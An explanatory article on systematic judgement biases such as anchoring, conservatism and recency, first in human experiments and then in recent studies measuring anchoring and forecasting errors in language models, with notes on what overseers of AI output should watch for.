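# Systematic judgement errors in AI systems and in the people who oversee them

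## Systematic errors and the standards they are measured against

People make errors when they estimate quantities and probabilities, and psychologists can predict the direction of many of these errors. Experimenters have studied them since the 1960s, mostly in human volunteers. Language models, the AI systems that generate text, now also produce estimates, forecasts and decisions. Their overseers (the people or other models that check, approve or rely on an AI system's output) have to judge how much to trust that output. Both the models and their overseers can make systematic errors, and the methods for detecting these errors come largely from the earlier research on people.

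In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) had participants estimate quantities such as the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. An experimenter first spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was above or below that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. The number on the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations, so the medians should have differed only by chance. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

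### Bias, noise and benchmark answers

A systematic error, or bias, is a deviation from the correct answer that keeps the same direction across repeated judgements. Noise is scatter in judgements that has no consistent direction. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 97% and five people answer 60, 70, 75, 80 and 90. Their mean is 75, so the bias is 22 points downwards, and the spread of the answers around 75 is noise. The mean squared error splits exactly into these two parts:

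mean squared error = bias² + variance = 22² + 100 = 584

Asking a hundred more people of the same kind would give a steadier mean, but it would still be near 75. Second opinions reduce noise but do little to correct an error that everyone shares.

A claim of bias needs a benchmark, because an answer of 75% can be called too low only by comparison with what it should have been. Experimenters get benchmarks from three places. The simplest is a true value that someone can look up, such as the length of a river. Judging probability forecasts against true values takes many cases. Rain on Saturday does not prove that a 30% forecast of rain was wrong, but if it rains on half of a forecaster's 30% days, over many such days, the forecasts are too low.

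Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating the probability of a hypothesis on new evidence, provides a standard for assessing a judgement before the outcome is known. It applies whenever the problem specifies how likely each hypothesis was at the start and how likely the evidence is under each one.

A known random process also provides a standard for judging forecasts. The experimenter generates a series of numbers by a rule with a random component and can compute the best possible forecast from that rule. If each value tends to lie half as far from the long-run average as the value before it, then the best forecast after a reading of 10 above average is 5 above. Someone who keeps forecasting 8 above after such readings is overreacting, whatever number comes up next. Roulette is an even simpler process. Tversky and Kahneman noted that after a long run of red most people believe black is due, although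 the chances on the next spin have not changed.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the pull of an estimate towards a number seen beforehand. The anchoring index measures its size:

anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchor has no effect on people's estimates, and an index of 1 means that people give the anchor itself as their estimate. For the question about the United Nations, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

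The index depends on the choice of anchors. If the distance between them doubles and the estimates don't change, the index halves. *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995) therefore collected estimates from a separate calibration group and used their 15th and 85th percentiles as the low and high anchors for everyone else. This makes the distance between anchors comparable across questions, whatever their units, so experimenters can pool the results. One of the questions, cited in a later paper on anchoring, *What have I just done?*, was about the length of the Mississippi. People who were first asked whether it was longer or shorter than 2,000 miles gave larger estimates than people who were asked about 70 miles.

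The index compares two groups, so it can reveal bias even when nobody knows the true value. However, it assumes that the anchor is uninformative. People may reasonably treat a number in a question as a hint and give it some weight. The wheel of fortune rules this out because participants saw the number being picked at random. Experiments that put the anchor in the wording of the question are more open to this objection.

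Anchors can also come from a person's own unfinished arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people multiply the first few numbers and then adjust upwards by too little. The difference between the medians shows the effect of the starting point, but only comparison with the correct answer shows that both were far too low.

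### Order effects

The students saw the same eight numbers, so the order should not have affected their answers, but it did. The order of evidence can affect beliefs in the same way. When pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies their effects, which gives the same result in any order. If two people see the same independent evidence in different orders and end with different beliefs, at least one of them is wrong, and the experimenter can tell without calculating the right answer.

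Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's 1992 belief-adjustment model explains how the order of evidence can affect a judgement. In the model, a person adjusts their current belief after each item. Unfavourable evidence lowers the belief more when it is high, and favourable evidence raises it more when it is low. For example, a person might start at 50%, with a favourable item closing half the distance to 100% and an unfavourable item halving the belief. Favourable news followed by unfavourable takes this person to 75% and then to 37.5%, while the reverse order takes them to 25% and then to 62.5%. The later item has the larger effect in both cases. The model also allows for primacy, where earlier items have the larger effect, for instance when people read a short and simple series and give a single judgement at the end.

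Recency means giving the latest data or evidence more weight than the benchmark answer gives it. The benchmark matters because in some series the latest value deserves most of the weight. Yesterday's temperature is a better guide to today's than last month's is, so a forecaster who relies on it makes no error. But when chips are drawn at random from a single bag, their order carries no information about the bag's contents, so giving the latest chip more weight than the others is an error.

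### Conservatism

Conservatism here means moving a belief in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule prescribes. Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards studied it in the 1960s with bags of coloured chips, and a version of their task shows how to measure it.

One bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other holds 30% red and 70% blue. An experimenter picks a bag by the toss of a coin and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before the next draw. Eight are red and four are blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. Four of the red chips cancel the four blue ones, which leaves

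odds = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

Now suppose that a participant answers 75%. To see how far short this falls, it helps to take the natural logarithm of the odds. On that scale each chip counts the same, plus or minus 0.85, and the whole sample adds up to 3.39. An answer of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, or 1.10 on the log scale. The update slope is the observed change in log-odds divided by the change that Bayes' rule prescribes:

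update slope = 1.10 / 3.39 ≈ 0.32

A slope of 1 is correct, and a slope below 1 is conservatism. A single red chip would justify 70%, so this participant inferred little more from a surplus of four red chips than they should have from one.

Phillips and Edwards described underreaction with a rule that works on the probabilities themselves. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, state it as

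new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian belief

where γ is 1 for a perfect Bayesian and below 1 for someone who underreacts. Applied once to the whole sample, an answer of 75% gives a γ of about 0.53. The same answer thus looks like half of the correct movement on one scale and a third of it on the other, so figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same measure.

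The evidence for conservatism in tasks of this kind is extensive. Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review covers some 500 experimental treatments from 21 papers in which people drew inferences from simple binary signals. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) quotes the review's first conclusion: "Underinference is by far the dominant direction of bias." The review also found that people underreact more as observations accumulate, and that their beliefs depend on whether they see the evidence piece by piece or all at once.

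A slope below 1 may not always be an error. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) shows that some apparent departures from Bayes' rule are what the rule prescribes for a person who doubts the stated information. Suppose someone sees one red chip and thinks there is an even chance that the description of the bags is worthless, in which case red is equally likely from either bag. Their likelihoods for red become 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, so the right answer for them is 60%. An experimenter who assumed full trust would record a slope of about 0.48.

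Distrust can be tested as an explanation, so it cannot excuse every mistake. Under Bayes' rule with full trust, only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, so making a signal rarer by the same proportion under every hypothesis does not change the conclusion. A person who has doubts will react to the rarity itself, much as an email from a colleague asking for money raises the suspicion of a scam. Noor and Yang also cite a 2026 experiment by Hu in which 95% of participants behaved as though they did not fully trust the information structure. Transparent bags and honest instructions reduce doubt but may not remove it.

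Bervoets and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which is that all the explanations a learner considers may be wrong. One of their examples is a person who believes that diet and sleep affect health independently when diet also affects sleep. In the long run, a strict Bayesian settles on the candidate closest to the truth. A learner who follows the rule with γ, and lets γ shrink at a suitable rate as observations accumulate, ends up predicting as well as the best mixture of the candidates, which in this example is the truth. Slow updating does not guarantee this advantage, since they also show that another underreacting rule ends up where the strict Bayesian does. The result applies mainly outside the laboratory, where learners are not given a correct list of hypotheses. In the task with two bags the list is complete, so the Bayesian answer is still correct.

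### Why people overreact in one task and underreact in another

Conservatism is hard to reconcile with other findings in which people make too much of the evidence. Tversky and Kahneman described a man called Dick in terms that gave no clue to his profession. They told some participants that he came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Participants put the chance that he was an engineer at 50% in both cases, so an uninformative description led them to ignore the starting probability. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, observe that surveys of economic and financial forecasts mostly find overreaction, while experiments on inference mostly find underreaction.

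Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed a reconciliation in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992). They distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it looks, from its weight, meaning how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, for example, strength is the warmth of the letter and weight is the credibility of its writer. People attend too much to strength and too little to weight.

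In an urn problem from 1974, two thirds of the balls are one colour and one third are another, and people judge whether the majority is red or white. One person draws 5 balls and gets 4 red and 1 white. Another draws 20 and gets 12 red and 8 white. Most people find the first sample more convincing evidence of a red majority because 80% looks more decisive than 60%. If both possibilities are equally likely at the start, the correct odds of a red majority are 8 to 1 for the small sample and 16 to 1 for the large one.

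Tversky (1990), in *Decision under Conflict*, used the distinction to explain both sets of results. Edwards showed participants large samples of moderate strength, and people who neglect sample size are too conservative about such evidence. Researchers who trust small studies too much are in the reverse situation. They see striking results from little data and become overconfident. Tversky and Griffin found a parallel in a series of prisoner's dilemma games, in which each of two players chooses whether to cooperate. People were clearly overconfident when predicting the choices of someone they had met briefly, but slightly underconfident about their own choices, about which they had far more evidence.

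Augenblick and colleagues tested a much wider range of signal strengths than earlier experimenters had. In all the one-signal experiments that Benjamin reviewed, the signal pointed to the right state at least 60% of the time. In the new experiment, 500 people saw one card and judged whether it came from a green deck with more spades than diamonds or a purple deck with the reverse. The experimenters varied the mix of suits. When the signal was right at least two thirds of the time, people inferred too little from it, as in the older work. When it was right less than 60% of the time, they inferred too much, and they treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were.

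In a 2023 draft, Augenblick and colleagues fitted a curve to these answers. When strength is measured in log-odds, perceived strength is 0.88 times the true strength raised to the power 0.76. The table shows what this curve implies for someone who starts at 50%.

| How often the signal is right (also the correct answer) | Answer on the fitted curve | Update slope |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 1.9 |
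| 60% | 61% | 1.1 |
| 70% | 68% | 0.92 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.73 |

The slope crosses 1 at a signal that is right about 64% of the time. On the same curve, a single signal as strong as the 12 chips would produce an answer of about 90%. An answer of 75% would need a further cause, plausibly participants' underreaction to the number of signals, which the draft also reports.

The proposed mechanism links bias to noise. People usually know which conclusion the evidence favours but have only a rough sense of how much it should change their beliefs. They therefore shift their estimate of its strength towards an intermediate value, which is too high for weak evidence and too low for strong evidence. Individual answers vary widely, but their average is wrong in a consistent direction. In line with this account, the effect was larger in people whose inferences varied more from trial to trial and in people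 with less practice at the task. *Cognitive uncertainty*, a paper on people's doubts about their own reasoning, likewise reports that those who feel unsure give answers closer to the middle.

Card decks are artificial, but the result recurs elsewhere, which is the strongest reason to take it seriously. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a hypothetical game unfolded. The fans overreacted to a basket in the first quarter, when it means little, and underreacted to one in the fourth. The researchers also examined prices from about 260,000 sporting events and roughly 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index. Nobody knows the correct probabilities in these markets, so they tested a consequence of Bayes' rule, that beliefs should on average move only as much as uncertainty falls. Someone at 50% who sees one chip from the two bags goes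 to 70% or 30%, a squared movement of 0.04, and the variance of the outcome drops from 0.25 to 0.21, which is also 0.04. Market prices moved too much when the outcome was still far off. In the last two weeks before an option expired, they moved no more than the fall in uncertainty, and sometimes less. Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so this evidence is less direct than the experiments.

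The theory assumes, as its authors acknowledge, that people notice the signal and can tell which way it points. For ambiguous news, they expect underreaction more generally. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* adds that the pattern can break down when people neglect several features of the evidence at once. The experiments do establish that an update slope from one task is a poor description of a person, because the same participants can appear to underreact in a study that uses only strong signals and overreact in one that uses only weak signals.

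### Eliciting a probability from a person or a language model

The way an experimenter asks for a probability can change the answer. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to name values for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, so that the odds of the truth lying on a given side of each value were 9 to 1. A second group saw the median values and judged the odds directly. Without bias, the second group's median odds would also have been 9 to 1, but they were 3 to 1. The first group's answers were too extreme and the second group's too cautious. Inferring beliefs from bets avoids asking for a number, but Tversky reported that people prefer to bet on subjects they feel they know, even when they judge the chances to be equal.

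Overseers also have to weigh a machine's output against other evidence, and two biases can distort that judgement. Automation bias is accepting the output when the available evidence should have led them to reject it. Confirmation bias is seeking evidence that supports what they already believe, or giving such evidence too much weight.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a large corpus of text. In post-training, developers tune it on instructions, on people's preferences between answers, and on rewards for good results. The finished model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text, so an experimenter can elicit a probability from it in two ways. The first is to ask for a number and read what the model writes, for example "75%". The written number can change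 between runs, so the experimenter needs repeated runs to tell bias from noise. The second is to ask a question with fixed answers and read the token probabilities directly. If the model gives 0.60 to "Yes" and 0.20 to "No", rescaling these to add up to 1 yields 75% for "Yes". This avoids the scatter from repeated sampling, but it measures how likely a word is to follow a particular wording, so rephrasing the question can change the result. Training does not guarantee that the two methods agree, so the same model can have one update slope by its stated numbers and another by its token probabilities.

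## Anchoring in language models' numerical estimates

Testing a language model for anchoring takes only a prompt that contains a number and asks for an estimate. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, ran such a test (Experiment A) on several recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The paper also reports other experiments on judgement, including one on base rates. It is a single-author preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

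### The same numbers, labelled random or reliable

Jhang used 50 questions with known numerical answers. The high anchor was the true value times 1.5, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. Some prompts presented the anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. Other prompts attributed the same number to a reliable reference source. Jhang gave the model each prompt in a new conversation, without tools or web search.

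Since the two anchors differ from the truth by the same ratio, Jhang measured their pull on a logarithmic scale:

log anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

Suppose the true value is 100, so the anchors are 150 and 66.7, and a model answers 108 after the high anchor and 96 after the low one. The index is then

ln(108/96) / ln(150/66.7) = 0.118 / 0.811 ≈ 0.15

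If the model's answer is a weighted average (in logs) of the anchor and the estimate it would have given without an anchor, the index is the weight on the anchor, which is about 15% here.

The table shows the average index for six configurations when the model answered with a single number. A configuration is a model with fixed settings, including how much it reasons before answering. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The last column gives the share of unanchored estimates that Jhang counted as known answers in a trial run on ten other questions.

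| Configuration | Index, random number | Index, reliable source | Answers already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) | 80% |
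| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) | 15% |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely shifted their estimates towards a number labelled as random, but they moved almost halfway towards the same number when it was described as reliable. In the classic experiments, people had an anchoring index of around 0.4 for numbers they had seen a wheel pick at random.

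The last column makes this result harder to interpret. A model that can already answer a question correctly has no reason to shift its estimate towards the anchor, so an average over mostly such questions can hide a sizeable effect on the rest. If Gemini with high reasoning could already answer 80% of the questions correctly and the anchor had no effect on those, an average index of 0.03 would mean an index of roughly 0.17 on the remaining 20%.

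Prior knowledge cannot fully explain the results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, however. If GPT-6.1 Sol had ignored the reliable source on the 80% of questions it could answer and adopted the source's number on all the others, its average index would have been 0.20, but it was 0.43. Unless the 50 questions were much harder than the ten in the trial run, the model must have moved towards a wrong number on many questions that it could answer unaided. So its answers could shift, but a random number did not shift them. The same check is not possible for Gemini with high reasoning, because its index was close to zero for both labels.

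The two open-weight models at the bottom of the table have a different problem, noisy estimates. The anchors are only a factor of 2.25 apart, so the index divides any scatter in the estimates by 0.811. If a model's two answers to a question differ tenfold by chance, the index for that question is 2.8 or −2.8. When Jhang repeated 40 of the calls, GPT-6.1 Sol returned the same number 37 times and gpt-oss-120b only 14 times. An interval from −0.92 to 0.97 is compatible with both no anchoring and nearly complete anchoring.

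Jhang also asked each model for five estimates with weights and took their weighted mean. This made gpt-oss-120b's answers much steadier, and its anchoring index for random numbers was then 0.20 (interval 0.03 to 0.42). The data do not show whether the new format changed the size of the effect or only made it easier to detect, but they are a reason not to treat the 0.04 in the table as evidence that the model resists anchoring.

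Jhang preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses, the rules for missing data and the smallest effects of interest on 22 October 2026, before collecting the main data. This prevents a researcher from choosing an analysis because it gives a striking result. The plan excluded models that knew too many answers from the formal tests of anchoring, which ruled out GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini. Only Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b were formally tested for the pull of random numbers, and neither showed a significant effect. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the upper end of the interval is also just below 0.10, the smallest index Jhang had set as meaningful. The contrast between random and reliable labels was not formally tested in any configuration, so it is descriptive evidence, although for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 the difference is far larger than its margin of error. Jhang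 also discloses departing from the plan by keeping 359 completed answers from GPT-6.1 Sol after a file error.

### Whether stronger models resist anchors

Thirty of Jhang's questions came from SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) used the set to compare 11 models. In 60 of the questions, the model first says whether the answer is higher or lower than a given number, then estimates it. The other 40 begin with an unrelated sentence. For example, "The slot machine stopped on 114" comes before a question about the weight of a pelican.

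Huang and colleagues put most questions to each model 100 times per condition. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the difference between the answers given after high and low anchors was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4, the bottom of the 0.4 to 0.6 range they give for people. For the unrelated sentences, they required a significant difference and an average change in the answer of more than 20%. These are the results for five of the models.

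| Model | Index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Unrelated-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models show less anchoring than small ones and that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, show the least. The gap between small and large models is wide. The evidence that reasoning reduces anchoring is weaker because it comes from two models that also differ from GPT-4o in size and training. Unrelated numbers influenced one of them slightly more than they influenced GPT-4o.

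Huang and colleagues' measure also mixes bias with noise. On some questions the estimates moved away from the anchor, which gives a negative index, and they took absolute values before averaging. A model with an index of 0.3 on one question and −0.3 on another has no consistent bias, yet its average is 0.3. Small models give more erratic answers, so part of their apparent anchoring may be noise. Taking the median of many answers limits this problem for the comparison questions. But the measure for unrelated numbers averages the absolute difference between individual answers, so a model with variable answers would score above zero even if the added sentence had no effect.

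In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) told models playing the seller in price negotiations to use anchoring and found that it influenced the outcome, as it does with people. According to Jhang, they too observed less anchoring in reasoning models. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, a test of five models in a pricing scenario, reports an index of 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5. The other three models gave the same price in all 20 runs under both anchors. Twenty identical answers to one question amount to a single observation, so they are weak evidence of how those models would do on other questions.

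Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that hints in the prompt consistently biased stronger models. They compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and counted a model as anchored when its answers were significantly higher after high hints than after low ones. Jhang adds that the effect persisted when the models were asked to reason step by step or to ignore the hint.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Lou and Sun tested whether a shift is reliable, and a model with little scatter in its answers can shift very reliably by a small amount. Their stronger models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, neither of which is a reasoning model, and Huang and colleagues also found anchoring in GPT-4o on more than a third of the comparison questions. The type of hint also matters. Huang and colleagues describe the hints in Lou and Sun's study as facts and expert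 opinions, which makes them closer to Jhang's reliable source than to a random number. A recent model that ignores random numbers but follows apparently reliable ones could look resistant in one experiment and susceptible in the other.

AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, separates an anchor's relevance from how it is presented. According to Jhang, it distinguishes plausible from irrelevant anchors across several prompt pathways, or ways the number can enter the prompt. A single anchoring score for a model would average over these differences.

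Jhang's comparison of two versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash tests the effect of reasoning more directly, because only the amount of reasoning differs. Random numbers had almost no effect on the estimates in either version, so there was almost nothing for extra reasoning to remove. The index for the reliable source was 0.22 with low reasoning and 0.01 with high reasoning. The intervals overlap slightly, and Jhang collected part of the high-reasoning data later, so this difference needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

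A model's confidence in its answer may affect anchoring more than its general ability does. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) summarises an earlier study by Owusu and Feldman, which found that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. Confidence means how strongly the model's probabilities favour one answer. Suppose an anchor triples the odds of the answer it matches. If a model gives 95% probability to a wrong answer and 1% to the anchor's value, the anchor's value rises to about 3% and the model still favours the wrong answer. If another model gives 30% to the right answer and 15% to the anchor's value, the anchor's value rises to about 35% while the right answer falls to about 23%, so the model now favours the anchor's value.

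In Jhang's data, the models were usually more accurate when they were more confident. Across all six configurations, they made larger errors on anchored questions when their five weighted estimates were further apart, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.90. An overseer who sees a model resist an anchor therefore learns that the model was confident in its answer. Such answers are usually more accurate, but Owusu and Feldman's result shows that a model can also resist an anchor because it is confident in a wrong answer.

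### What happens inside the models

A model's written answer shows only one draw from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) examined these probabilities in six small open models, the largest being Llama-2-7B. The prompts said that a roulette wheel had landed on a number, which served as the anchor, and then asked about percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that are Asian countries. For each prompt, he computed the probability of every answer from 0% to 100%, rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1, and used them to calculate a weighted average answer. He then replaced the low anchor with a high one and measured how far this average moved.

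Most of the shifts were towards the anchor, but their size varied widely between models. The method uses the whole distribution, so it has no sampling noise. Only the anchor changes between the two prompts, so the anchor must have caused the shift. However, the 101 probabilities all come from the same pair of prompts and provide few independent observations, so Valencia-Clavijo treats his significance tests on them as diagnostics.

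He also estimated how much the anchor contributed relative to the rest of the prompt. He divided each prompt into four parts (the scene, the comparison, the request for an estimate and the anchor) and computed the log-probability of each answer for all 16 combinations of parts. The anchor's contribution, known as its Banzhaf value, is the average change in log-probability from adding the anchor to each of the eight combinations of the other parts. A difference of 0.69 in this value corresponds to doubling the probability.

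These contributions did not always move in the same direction as the estimates. One possible reason is that four of the eight combinations leave out the request for an estimate, and a number may have a different effect in such a fragment than in a complete prompt. The Banzhaf value gives fragments and complete prompts equal weight. It describes how the output depends on parts of the input, and Valencia-Clavijo makes no claim about the model's internal computation.

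Owusu and colleagues studied the computation behind anchoring in language models. They turned 100 questions from an existing collection of anchoring items into multiple-choice questions with nine options, ranging from the low anchor to the high one. A sentence about a slot machine introduced the anchor. The control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs with the same number of tokens, so the comparison isolates the effect of the number from that of the rest of the sentence. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in a base version, which has only been pretrained, and a version tuned to follow instructions.

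All four models' estimates shifted towards the anchors. The shifts are fractions of the range of options, so adding the downward and upward shifts gives a rough anchoring index. This index is 0.25 for base Qwen and 0.34 for tuned Qwen, compared with 0.08 and 0.09 for the two versions of Llama. The base models already showed the effect, so instruction tuning cannot be its only source.

Owusu and colleagues then used circuit localisation to find the parts of the network that carry the effect. They treated the model as a graph of components joined by pathways, and tracked the gap between its score for the correct option and its score for the anchor's option. In base Qwen, high anchors reduced this gap by 2.29 on average, which cuts the odds of the correct option over the anchor's option about tenfold. They used gradients to estimate how much each component and pathway influenced the gap, ranked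 them by that estimate, and tested the ranking by intervening in the network.

The researchers ran the control prompt but replaced the model's internal activity with its activity from the anchored prompt everywhere except in the highest-ranked pathways. Suppose the gap is 3 on the control prompt and 1 on the anchored prompt. If keeping a small set of pathways gives a gap of 2.8, that set recovers 1.8 of the lost 2 points, or 90%. Average recovery across circuits of different sizes was between 92% and 97% with the best method for ranking pathways, and between 36% and 67% with the simplest method for ranking whole components. The effect therefore depends more on particular connections than on a few biased components.

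High and low anchors used nearly the same pathways within a model. Qwen's pathways were in the middle and later layers, and Llama's were in earlier ones. Huang and colleagues, who also swapped internal activity between prompts, had found the effect mainly in early layers. Sparse circuits transferred less reliably between a base model and its tuned version, so a correction aimed at one model's pathways might fail after further training.

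The researchers changed the network's activity and observed the result, so this is causal evidence about how the signal travels. But it explains the gap between two scores, which is only a proxy for anchoring. In tuned Llama with high anchors, the correlation between changes in the gap and shifts in the model's estimates was only 0.18. The experiment also had no condition in which the number in the prompt was useful. The same pathways might carry any number from the prompt to the answer, including one that the model ought to use, so finding them does not show whether the model is making an error.

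### Whether using the number is an error

The objection that a number in a question can be a reasonable hint applies to models as well as to people. The philosopher David Thorstad takes a "vindicatory approach", on which an apparent bias may turn out to be a reasonable response to the situation. In a negotiation, for instance, the seller's opening price is evidence of what the seller will accept, so the anchoring that Takenami and colleagues observed need not be a mistake.

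Some simple statistics show when the objection holds. Suppose a model's unaided estimate and the number in the prompt are independent and each is right on average (in logs). The best weight on the number is then

weight = (variance of own estimate) / (variance of own estimate + variance of the source)

A model should give the number a weight of 0.5 if it is as uncertain as the source, and almost none if it is sure of the answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the reliable source a weight close to 0.5, but Jhang's prompts do not specify how accurate that source is, so that condition has no benchmark answer. The pattern Owusu and Feldman found is equally ambiguous when the number could be a hint, because the formula also gives the number more weight when the model is unsure.

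A random number should get a weight of 0, however uncertain the model is. Jhang's random condition therefore has a known correct weight, which experiments with expert opinions and opening prices lack. However, the model is only told that the number is random, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's participants watched the wheel spin. Noor and Yang showed that people who doubt the stated information can depart from the textbook answer without making a mistake. Such doubt matters little for GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose answers barely moved. It could excuse some of the anchoring in weaker models, but not very convincingly, because a slot machine is such an unlikely source of information about pelicans. The smaller models in the studies by Huang and colleagues and by Owusu and colleagues were probably making a real error.

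GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 clearly distinguished between numbers labelled random and numbers labelled reliable, but a label does not make a number accurate, and those labelled reliable were always wrong by a factor of 1.5. A false claim of authority would shift GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates more than a stray number would, so overseers should also look for such claims.

### Memorised questions and memorised answers

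Language models learn from text that includes decades of research on anchoring. A model given the United Nations question might reproduce the human result because that result was in its training data, or it might recognise the trick and give the true percentage. Either way, its answer is weak evidence of how it handles an unfamiliar number. Valencia-Clavijo therefore ran the original United Nations question only as a check and left it out of his totals. His other questions covered different groups of countries, and some used new pairs of anchors, always 55 points apart.

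Jhang took 30 of the 50 questions and their true values from SynAnchors, wrote the other 20 himself, and set new anchors for all 50. The new wording makes it unlikely that a model has seen the exact items before. The models may still recognise the design, since a random number followed by "higher or lower?" is the standard form of an anchoring experiment. The indices in the table pool old and new questions, so they cannot show whether the models resisted random numbers equally well on both.

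Writing new questions does even less to prevent models from relying on memorised answers. Jhang's own questions ask for facts that anyone can verify, and a model may have learned those facts in training without seeing the questions. Huang and colleagues chose questions that were unfamiliar to common models and tested for prior knowledge of the answers. Six of the ten questions in Jhang's trial run came from their set, and the newest models knew between 70% and 85% of the ten answers. As models improve, they know more of the facts that were chosen for being unfamiliar, which makes them appear more resistant to anchors.

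Comparing the two labels partly addresses this problem because the true answer is equally familiar under both. The comparison shows that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 responded differently to the labels, but not how much a random number would shift their estimates on a question they could not already answer well. Testing that would require quantities that appear in no training text and enough repeated runs to distinguish a small effect from noise.

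## Recency in language models' forecasts of a series

In *Overreaction in Expectations* (2023), Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues tested whether people give the latest value too much weight when they forecast a computer-generated series of numbers. Two groups of economists later gave the same task to language models, which could not have memorised how the series continued because it was newly generated. One group found strong overreaction in a mid-sized open model, and the other found very little in the short-term forecasts of three larger models.

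### The task and its correct answer

Each value in the series is a fraction of the previous one plus a random shock:

next value = ρ × latest value + shock

The fraction ρ (rho) is the persistence of the series. The shocks average zero, so if the long-run mean is 0, the best forecast of the next value is ρ times the latest one. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 10, the correct forecast is 2. A forecaster who acts as if ρ were 0.6 predicts 6, giving the latest value three times the correct weight. When ρ is 0, the latest value carries no information about the next one, and the correct forecast is 0. When ρ is 1, the series does not tend to return to a mean, and the correct forecast is the latest value.

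Afrouzi and colleagues recruited about 207 people online and assigned each to a series with a ρ of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The shocks had a standard deviation of 20. Participants saw a graph of 40 past values and forecast the next two. They then saw the next value and forecast again, for 40 rounds.

Perceived persistence is the ρ that best fits a person's forecasts. An experimenter estimates it as the slope from a regression of the person's forecasts of the next value on the latest values. The slope is 0.6 for the forecaster who says 6 after a 10. People's perceived persistence was higher than the true ρ, and the gap was widest when the true ρ was low.

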